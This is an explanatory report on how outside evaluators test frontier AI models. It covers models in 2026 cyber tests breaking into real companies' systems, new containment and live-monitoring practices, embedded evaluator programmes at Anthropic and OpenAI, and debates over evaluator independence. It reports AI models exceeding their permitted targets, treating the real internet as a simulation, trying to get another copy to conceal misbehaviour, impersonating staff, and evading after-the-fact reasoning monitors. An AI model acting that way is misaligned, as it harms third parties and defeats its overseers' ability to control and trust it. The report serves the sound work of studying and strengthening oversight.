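The affected organisations had not agreed to take part in a test, and at least two did not know that anyone had broken in. Until someone told them, they could not change stolen passwords, restore deleted records or warn their customers. The developer and the evaluator both hold records of the attack, so each might expect the other to notify the victims. Anthropic contacted the victims in its case itself. Irregular says it made sure that affected parties were told, but does not say who told them or when.

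Google learned of its incidents at the end of July and decided it did not have to announce them, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Victims need a warning whether or not an incident is announced, but a public announcement also lets other evaluators look for the same fault in their own tests. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had published an account of a different incident, and without that search Irregular's connection might have stayed open longer.

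US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta on 7 August to ask when it had detected its incident, when it had told the victims and whether it had informed any federal agency. She also asked who at Meta can approve running a model with reduced safeguards. Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. A containment standard would help only if someone checked that evaluators met it, since Irregular's tests were already supposed to be offline.

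Nobody has settled who is legally liable. The Record raised possible questions under computer-misuse and data-protection law, but it was unclear in August whether any authority had opened an investigation. Irregular and the three developers that had come forward by then did not answer Martin's questions about police contact or legal action by the victims.

The main hacking offences in Britain and the United States require a person to have knowingly or intentionally gained access without permission. A company that believed its test was sealed could argue that it had no such intention. A victim might have a better chance suing the companies for negligence. The parties would then dispute which checks were reasonable and how the developer and the evaluator should divide the cost. After the summer of 2026, either company would find it much harder to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

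### What the evaluators changed

Anthropic paused third-party cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them after asking evaluators to commit to a set of practices. Tests should have no internet access by default, and evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision, and confirm that each challenge can be solved. Prompts should state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet access may be false.

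Anthropic's replays suggest that such instructions help but that their effect can fade. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of the permitted targets immediately before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when three more turns came between the reminder and the step. Anthropic inserted these reminders into runs that had already gone wrong, so a clear instruction at the start might work better. Still, a run can last more than 30 hours, and relying on an opening instruction for that long would be unwise.

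The new practices therefore also require live monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves the permitted area, a human must be alerted and the run must end. AISI is introducing live monitoring as well. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes a warning from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that detection after the fact "will not be enough". OpenAI plans to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes when its most capable unreleased models behave in worrying ways. That is faster than most reviews, but 15 systems ran the PyPI package in about an hour, so some attacks could cause damage before anyone responds.

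Monitors can also miss incidents. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. But a separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A simple rule that ends a run whenever a supposedly offline machine reaches an outside address would not have this weakness.

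Evaluators disagree more about whether to allow internet access. Semafor reported in early August that Irregular had cut it off entirely for the models it tests. But later that month, Lahav argued that some models may need controlled access so that tests resemble the real threat, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). AISI is taking a middle course by adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges and requiring a justification each time someone wants to turn on internet access. An agent could then download approved tools without being able to message strangers. These controls make tests somewhat less realistic, but a test rarely needs access to the whole internet.

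A convincing copy of the internet inside the sandbox would be safer than a live connection, but it would also make it more reasonable for a model to mistake the real internet for a replica, as happened in Irregular's research-model case. Models in these cases treated the real world as a test and behaved worse, whereas evaluators usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave unusually well.

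Irregular promised a white paper on running cyber tests safely, but by early November it had given no publication date. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes the same problem elsewhere. In three events in October, agents in an outside evaluation involving Trajectory Labs probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff, but accessed no private data. The evaluation tested alignment, so containment rules written only for cyber tests might not have covered it.

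## How much access evaluators get

After the break-ins of summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators far more access to their internal work. The programmes that followed differ a great deal, because a developer can be generous with one kind of access and strict with another. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave generous access to the model itself, supplying a version with safeguards off and the raw chain of thought. But METR still depended on OpenAI's account of how the model had behaved inside the company, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

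### How deep an evaluator can look

Stephen Casper and colleagues made an early, detailed case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, an evaluator can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the evaluator can study the model's internal calculations and train it further. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built and tested the model, such as training data, code and internal test results.

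Black-box tests can reveal a failure but are a poor way to rule one out, because evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. An evaluator with the weights can search more efficiently by calculating which changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer.

Access to the chain of thought falls between black-box and white-box access, and several developers now grant it. It helps an evaluator tell a genuine solution from cheating.

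A model's chain of thought is less useful to evaluators when the model recognises a test without writing that it has. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this awareness among the reasons testing a finished model is not enough. An evaluator with access to the weights can look for signs of recognition in the model's internal calculations, suppress them and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

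Evaluators also need the model's weights or fine-tuning access to test whether a little extra training would bring out an ability that prompting does not. ARC Evals could not test this on GPT-4.

Evaluators need the training data and records to answer other questions. Developers report good scores on alignment tests, but Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. An evaluator who can see what the developer trained the model on and rewarded it for can check this directly.

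### Which version, for how long and with how much computing power

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Outside evaluators usually tested the last one, shortly before release, although OpenAI says it has also supported tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. With only the final checkpoint, an evaluator cannot tell when a dangerous tendency first appeared or whether the company's staff were already using the model by then. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development.

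The evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 followed the older norm for how long evaluators get access. METR had ten business days to use the model through Anthropic's API, a connection for sending requests to a model. A full time-horizon measurement takes METR at least one to two weeks and could have used up the whole period, so METR ran five selected tasks instead. Ten days was still fairly generous for the field, since Apollo had three days for GPT-6 Astra and Irregular typically has two or three for its cyber tests.

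A deadline that allows only one round of tests also leaves the developer to explain any surprising result.

Evaluators need a lot of computing power to measure how often a model does something rare. In the runs that Anthropic searched in July, models broke into real systems in about one of every 23,500 runs. At that rate, an evaluator would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. An outside evaluator is unlikely to run a long hacking test that many times before a release. Evaluators can get by with less computing power if the developer lets them search its records of runs it has already done.

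### Documents and staff

Evaluators need internal documents and records to learn whether a company's monitoring covers every place where its model works, and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Even unlimited use of the model would not reveal this. Four companies gave METR this kind of information for its review in early 2026. Documents can also change a conclusion. For example, Anthropic acknowledged only in the private version of its August risk report that AI might have more than doubled the company's pace of progress.

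Talking to staff helps when an evaluator does not know which document to request. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR used existing internal material, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to revise its first answer about training pressure on the chain of thought. A reviewer who had only the finished report would have had no reason to doubt that first answer.

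The access an evaluator needs depends on the question. To show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into the Zero Energy network, AISI used the model with its cyber safeguards disabled, a realistic target and enough time. Internal messages from OpenAI would have added little to that finding, but they would be much more useful for judging whether OpenAI's own agents could do harm unnoticed, or how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The case for deep access is therefore stronger for evaluating autonomy than for evaluating hacking ability.

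### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer and use its internal systems. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access", following a commitment to stronger outside assessment the month before.

Anthropic provides equipment and workspace for a six-member METR team, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) describes the team's access to internal tools and systems as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can redact some sensitive information but cannot veto METR's findings.

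Anthropic says it aims for evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. The risk-assessment team is a sensible benchmark for this, because METR can check that team's conclusions against much the same evidence. But if another department keeps something from the risk-assessment team, METR may not see it either.

Anthropic expanded METR's access in stages, from documents and interviews in 2025 to extensive internal data for METR's assessment of research speed in autumn 2026. At each stage, Anthropic could see how METR handled confidential material before sharing more.

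The autumn assessment also showed that much uncertainty can remain even after a developer opens its records. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reported that researchers at both organisations were still significantly uncertain about how to read it. Access did let METR base its doubts on the company's own data rather than on guesses about what that data contained.

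Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Embedded work is especially hard to repeat, because a second team can check the first team's results only if the developer lets it into the company to run the same analysis.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. The employee-like access it announced in October was for METR's team, so SecureBio and Accenture may have less access.

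### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first participants. Goodfire is an interpretability company that studies what happens inside AI models.

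OpenAI bases each organisation's access on what its assessment needs. It says assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). These can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible.

| Programme | Subject | People and time | What the developer opens | Main limits on access |
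|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Six people, from October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, nearly as for Anthropic's own risk team | Slightly less access than the risk team has |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | Conversations mainly with pre-approved staff |
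| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First of two planned assessments | Samples of checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks, from early December | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many old transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI decides on each request for more |
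| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs | Interpretability researchers | Model internals | Work serves mainly OpenAI's researchers |

The OpenAI pilots give evaluators much more access than ten days with an API. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. METR can choose its own priorities and design its own experiments within the selected training run, so it can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR has also preliminarily agreed to a further assessment of the monitors.

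Apollo has perhaps the hardest task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or the controls on it, or those of its successors. OpenAI wants Apollo to assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
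- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo could refute any of the first three claims with one clear counterexample. To support them, it would have to search widely enough that it would probably have found a counterexample if one existed. The terms of access therefore affect how much confidence a reassuring result from Apollo would justify. If its staff see only one part of the training and find no incentive for subversion, another part could still contain one.

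### Whether Goodfire's work counts as outside evaluation

According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

A government institute that reports only to its own government can still be an evaluator, because it can test a model and reach its own conclusions. Whether work counts as evaluation depends more on its purpose than on its audience. Apollo is assessing specific claims OpenAI makes about its models, and may conclude that they are unsupported. Goodfire's main objective is to help monitor, debug and align training runs, which is valuable technical help but part of building the models.

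Most of Goodfire's work therefore seems closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation. Part of it would count as third-party evaluation if Goodfire also tested a stated safety claim and published its own verdict. Based on what it has announced, OpenAI is better described as having three outside evaluators and one outside specialist.

Goodfire appears to want to stay separate from OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

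### Altman's pledge and the critics

OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. That is plausible, because the accord calls only for an independent outsider to assess whether a company's controls work. Altman's pledge was much stronger, and Mowshowitz noted that the announcement did not mention it. Transluce was blunt about the difference, writing in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

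Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

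Under Apollo's rules, for example, if an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion. Employees with the most important criticisms may be the least willing to let management know they want to talk. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. A list of approved contacts is likely to include the people who built a safeguard but omit someone on another team who has seen it fail.

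OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models most important for assessing its main safety claims. OpenAI also told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It intends to give Transluce broader access for a fuller assessment in early 2027.

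The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, but a weaker reason for offering so much less than Altman promised. Anthropic had no standards to follow either, and OpenAI had already worked with both METR and Apollo for years.

Apollo's complaint became public in early December, at most about a month into the programme. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo as saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether models could secretly act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI saw the job as limited to "one part of one model's training". Even before that, Apollo had judged the terms too weak for a credible embedded evaluation.

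Meinke's description covers much less than the four areas Apollo announced in November. Some of the disagreement could be about timing, because OpenAI had divided the work into two stages and described access in detail only for the first. But even the first claim, that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, covers more than one part of the training. If Meinke is right, Apollo may be able to find a problem in the part it examined but could not confirm the claim. OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute by opening the rest of the training records or by limiting its claim to that part.

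Apollo understandably accepted terms it considered inadequate, because refusing would have left it with no access. Its decision also lets OpenAI list a respected evaluator as a participant. Apollo partly protected itself by insisting on the right to explain its limits publicly, and Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. These disclosures put some pressure on OpenAI, since readers of the final report will see if it refused a reasonable request.

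### Secrets, leaks and the evaluator's own security

Developers have good reasons to protect information that could help competitors or attackers, and an evaluator may work for several rivals. METR has had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so its staff could accidentally reveal one company's confidential information to another.

METR described its confidentiality precautions in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only researchers working on an evaluation can use the model or see its output, and they work on a separate, secret copy of METR's software. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

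METR's policy also lists ways to leak a secret accidentally. A display outside a meeting room may show the name of a confidential project. Even telling someone that METR does not have access to a certain model can reveal information, because people can work out by elimination which models it does have.

A month after METR published this account, attackers stole one of its API keys, a code that lets software use a model, and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, another group systematically probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

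The stolen key worked only for public models. A key to an unreleased model with its safeguards off would have been far more dangerous, because a thief could have used the model for hacking without any refusals. METR has several layers of protection against this, including a private network and a check on every request. Still, the incidents are a good reason to make access conditional on an evaluator's security, especially for the most capable models.

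Security concerns are a weaker argument against embedded evaluation than against outside evaluation. METR's staff at Anthropic use company equipment on company premises, and OpenAI provides Transluce with devices and a workspace. The developer can record what evaluators open and prevent them from copying it, so sensitive material does not have to pass through the evaluator's own network. An embedded evaluator with broad access may therefore be a smaller security risk than an outside one with an API key.

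Evaluators who work on site can still remember a secret and repeat it later. The developer can reduce that risk by screening them, as OpenAI does with Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The developer already accepts a similar risk with its own employees, many of whom will eventually work for a competitor. In December, EconoTimes ran a headline about a Financial Times report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems were highly vulnerable to state-backed hackers. If that is true, six more people, carefully screened and using company laptops, would add little to the risk.

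### Access between ten days and a staff badge

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching auditors' access to the level of confidence that an audit is meant to provide. It defines four levels of assurance. The first is the best practice of January 2026, when auditors still relied heavily on what the company told them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

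METR's programme at Anthropic looks close to the second level. The OpenAI pilots move towards it on the questions they cover, but each covers a separate, narrow subject, so it is difficult to judge the whole company from them. For example, Transluce might find that OpenAI's alignment tests are good without learning whether managers act on bad results.

The proposal also suggests ways to share sensitive material without giving everyone a copy. A few members of an audit team could read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise records the company considers too sensitive to show directly. Slack would be a reasonable place to try this. Its messages include personal matters, legal advice and business plans unrelated to safety, so a company has some reason to let evaluators search only the channels where staff discuss training, monitoring and incidents.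 A summary written by the developer's own model would be less convincing if the evaluator was investigating whether that model could deceive people.

Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers. This makes a blanket refusal to share such information with evaluators hard to defend, though a training method is easier to remember and take elsewhere than a set of accounts. A delay before evaluators move to a competitor would reduce that risk, and OpenAI's programme includes a cooling-off period.

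Giving evaluators deep access seems better than limiting them to a list of approved files and people when they examine a company's internal use of AI. The developer chooses that list based on the risks it already knows about, while outside evaluation is most useful for finding risks the developer has missed. Restrictions on copying, equipment and staff moves can protect secrets without limiting in advance what evaluators may discover.

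A company could deliberately deceive even evaluators who had an employee's access, because it can keep information from its own staff. Brundage and colleagues propose a scheme in which only the highest level of assurance would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. They judged in January that the two highest levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

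## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator with deep access still has to be willing to report what it finds. In October 2026, Anthropic said it wants outside evaluators to have expertise and independence. It defined independence as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition fairly well, but the operational condition is harder to meet because METR needs Anthropic's permission to work inside the company.

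An evaluator can be independent in some respects but not others. It may need a developer's money or continued access, its staff may have personal ties to the developer's staff, and the developer may choose which questions the evaluation covers. Even an evaluator with none of these dependencies may have no power to act on its findings.

### Where the main evaluators stand

| Evaluator | Money | What it would lose if a developer broke off relations | Who chooses the questions |
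|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, plus free tokens from developers | Unreleased models, internal records and tokens | Mostly METR, within the access it gets |
| Apollo Research | Generally charges clients the market rate | Fees and access | Apollo and the developer together |
| Irregular | Sells its services to the companies it tests | Revenue and access | The client decides what to buy, Irregular designs the tests |
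| Accenture | Consulting fees from many industries | The evaluation and possibly other business | Presumably Accenture and Anthropic together |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | British taxpayers | Access to unreleased models | AISI, following government priorities |

None of the five evaluators can stop a release or force a developer to hand over a document. AISI comes closest, because it reports to a government that could change the law.

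Apollo and METR disagree about fees. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), evaluators deserve fair pay, and Apollo wants the field to resemble established industries. It refuses pay that depends on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. These rules address the crudest kind of influence, but an evaluator paid a fixed fee still hopes to win the next contract.

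Transluce accepts some money that METR would refuse, and discloses it. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. These donors may well want someone to ask their employer hard questions, though many of them probably own shares in it. The figures count only people who worked for a developer when they donated, so they exclude gifts from former employees, even those who left recently and still own shares.

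METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from employees of AI developers, as long as none came from senior decision-makers and the donations made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations from these employees.

Accenture is the hardest evaluator to classify. It is so large that its success doesn't depend on any single evaluation, a kind of independence METR lacks. But it helps its clients use Claude, and in December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic for that purpose. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would exclude evaluators that have "other significant commercial business" with the developer. If the partnership is still running, Accenture probably fails that condition.

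Personal ties are a problem mainly for the nonprofits. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to developers' employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. AISI has also recruited staff from developers. Irregular and Accenture are probably influenced more by the wish to keep clients than by friendships.

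The choice of questions can undermine an evaluation even when nobody has a conflict of interest. For example, Apollo's complaint about the narrow scope of its pilot at OpenAI did not involve financial or personal ties.

### Does dependence change what evaluators report?

The general argument against trusting a dependent evaluator has three premises: dependence gives the evaluator an incentive to please the developer, this incentive changes its findings, and readers cannot detect the change.

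Evaluators have acknowledged this incentive. In its account of the four-company review in early 2026, METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". Barnes wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as one example. Other incentives work against this one. A developer gains little from a report that nobody believes, and an evaluator that never finds anything wrong will lose its reputation. But that loss takes years, and a developer can withhold its next model immediately.

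METR's account is also the best evidence that the incentive affects what evaluators publish. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its main conclusions. METR still stands by its conclusions.

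Cutting a weak, irrelevant claim is ordinary editing, but it becomes a bias if the evaluator would have kept a flattering claim of the same quality. METR does not describe a similar rule for cutting praise. The missing comparisons are a greater loss, because a regulator would want to know which of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the weakest monitoring, and few organisations other than METR had seen enough to judge. By METR's own account, dependence changed the report, though the changes it describes are to coverage and emphasis.

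It is hard to tell whether evaluators' dependence on developers has changed any verdicts. Evaluators have published findings unfavourable to developers. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed a threshold that the company said they had not, and Apollo criticised OpenAI in public while still working with it. Yet in its reviews of Anthropic's reports on Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and the July models, METR agreed each time that the risk was low or very low. We would expect this if the risk was low, but also if an evaluator was willing to criticise the details and not the conclusion. Nobody can tell which explanation is right until an evaluator has good evidence that a developer's overall verdict is wrong.

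The clearest sign that clients influence Irregular is that it let them speak first after the break-ins of 2026. This decision about disclosure does not show that Irregular adjusts its test scores.

Whether readers can detect a bias depends on the kind of evaluation. Outsiders can rerun tests of public models, and statisticians have reanalysed METR's time-horizon data and criticised its methods. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can tell which evaluators are competent and tough, and companies find it harder to get away with using friendly ones. She concedes that outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie outright.

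Confidential work is much harder to check. In the autumn assessment of Anthropic's research speed, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An evaluator with this kind of access has more to lose by offending the developer, and its readers can see less of the evidence behind its conclusions.

The argument therefore justifies discounting a dependent evaluator's reassuring findings, especially when the evidence is secret, but not its unwelcome ones. If METR or Irregular reports something that embarrasses a company it relies on, the finding is more credible because the evaluator had an incentive not to report it.

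### Gyges's case against METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators such as METR. He cited a precedent in banking, where regulators' supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. SE Gyges, who writes the newsletter *Very Sane AI*, replied that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic.

Gyges considers personal ties the most serious problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and a similar history between the accountant's managers and the client's managers would also matter. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw by that standard. METR is also much smaller than Anthropic, with about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands.

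Gyges also criticises METR's finances. Tokens are the main product that AI companies sell, so Gyges regards accepting them as little different from accepting cash. METR also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that RAND was meant to pass the money on to METR, but admits having no proof.

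Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Gyges would have preferred a contract giving a professional auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

METR had already conceded part of this in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, where it said it did not intend to claim that it was "providing meaningful oversight or accountability" and described the science of evaluation as its top priority. Gyges complains that METR should also have corrected Amodei's comparison with banking, which a general disclaimer does not do.

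AI companies and safety officials usually defend personal ties, as they did to Curi, by saying that the research community has always been small and that former employees of developers are well suited to the work. That explains why the ties exist but doesn't make them harmless. METR also told Axios that Christiano had joined the OpenAI board after the Hugging Face investigation ended. This answers the objection for that investigation, but METR would need to keep the investigator concerned away from future work on OpenAI.

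An evaluator can learn a good deal from a well-chosen sample of records, so the objection about size is weaker than it looks. Six people inside Anthropic could test whether particular safety claims are true, even though they could not watch everything the company does.

Gyges has a better point about tokens. Testing a model with free tokens is like crash-testing a car lent by its manufacturer, and creates little dependence by itself. But METR also uses free tokens for research and engineering, which saves it money. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that it could usefully spend around $5 million on each main line of its work in 2026. If the tokens are worth many millions, as Gyges believes, losing them could hurt METR about as much as losing a major donor. METR could answer much of this criticism by publishing the tokens' value and paying for those it uses outside evaluations.

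The route through RAND is the weakest part of the case. For it to soften a finding, donors several steps away would have to want a softer finding, and METR would have to know this and act on it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a broader argument that does not need proof of influence. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. Many people would have less trust in oil regulators' assessments if the regulators had similar connections to oil companies. Trust matters here because the main purpose of an outside evaluation is to give people outside the company grounds for confidence.

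Gyges is right that METR has no authority over Anthropic. The essay goes too far when it calls Amodei's comparison of METR to a banking regulator a malicious lie, since its only evidence of intent is that the comparison is a poor one. A team that can read internal records and publish its conclusions is better than no team, as long as nobody mistakes it for a regulator.

### Auditors and bank supervisors

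METR is more financially independent than accounting firms, because companies choose and pay their own auditors. Financial auditing relies on other protections: the law requires listed companies to have an audit, auditors follow detailed written standards, and in the United States a public board inspects the firms that audit listed companies.

These protections developed partly in response to failures. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI evaluators would affect Accenture, and perhaps Irregular, far more than METR.

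AI evaluators differ from accountants because they have no agreed standard of safety to apply and very few colleagues who could replace them. A company can replace an accountant who has a conflict of interest with one of thousands who know the same rules. If METR had to exclude everyone with a friend at Anthropic, it might have nobody left who understood the systems well enough to judge them.

Bank supervisors work for the state, a bank cannot send them away, and they can demand records and order changes. METR lacks this power most. Gyges writes that supervisors will send bank employees to prison, which is a matter for prosecutors and courts, but supervisors do have more power than METR. Amodei's comparison holds only for where the evaluators work and how much they can see.

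The comparison with bank supervisors favours METR in one respect, because METR publishes its conclusions while bank supervisors keep most of their findings confidential. Supervisors also do not always make full use of their legal powers. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not pushed hard enough to get them fixed. AISI works for the state, as bank supervisors do, but it tests models by agreement and cannot demand the access that they can.

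### Remedies and what they cost

Developers could pay into a common fund that hires evaluators, or taxpayers could cover the cost. Irregular would gain the most independence, because it would no longer need to please the company it tests to win more work. METR would gain little, since it takes no fees. Under either arrangement, developers would still control evaluators' access, which is their main source of leverage. Public money also makes evaluators dependent on a government, which can harm the public, as the American centre's silence shows. A fund that paid modest salaries could also lose experts. elizabethbarnes described METR's recruiting as constrained by its fundraising, given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies.

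Having a third body assign evaluators would go further, because a developer could not pick a lenient one. A 2013 experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, provides good evidence for this. Factories there normally hired and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

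The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of assignment alone is unclear. Rechecking a chimney reading is also much easier than rechecking a judgement about a model's hidden goals. In AI, assigning evaluators would mainly reduce their access. Anthropic opened its records to METR in stages as the two organisations worked together, and it would probably show less to an evaluator it didn't know unless the law required otherwise.

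*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers hand their internal tests to outside organisations, which run them and share the results. Its precedent is Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings since 1997 and in which car makers willingly take part to earn good ratings. However, evaluators can't buy an unreleased model the way a crash tester can buy a car from a dealer, so the scheme would suit public models much better.

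Another option is to use evaluators with fewer ties to the field. The contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for its clients, and Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rival developers have the expertise and no wish to please the company they are reviewing, but they would benefit from an unfavorable result and from learning that company's secrets.

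Rotating evaluators would limit how close an evaluator and a developer can become, but it would also discard the evaluator's knowledge of the developer. METR's follow-up questions in 2025 uncovered a mistake about how Anthropic had trained its models, and a newcomer might not have known what to ask. There are also so few evaluators that each would soon return to the same company. The AI Evaluator Forum prefers that developers embed several organisations at once and let them explain where their conclusions differ. This keeps the expertise and makes a lenient evaluator easier to spot, although it exposes the developer's secrets to more people.

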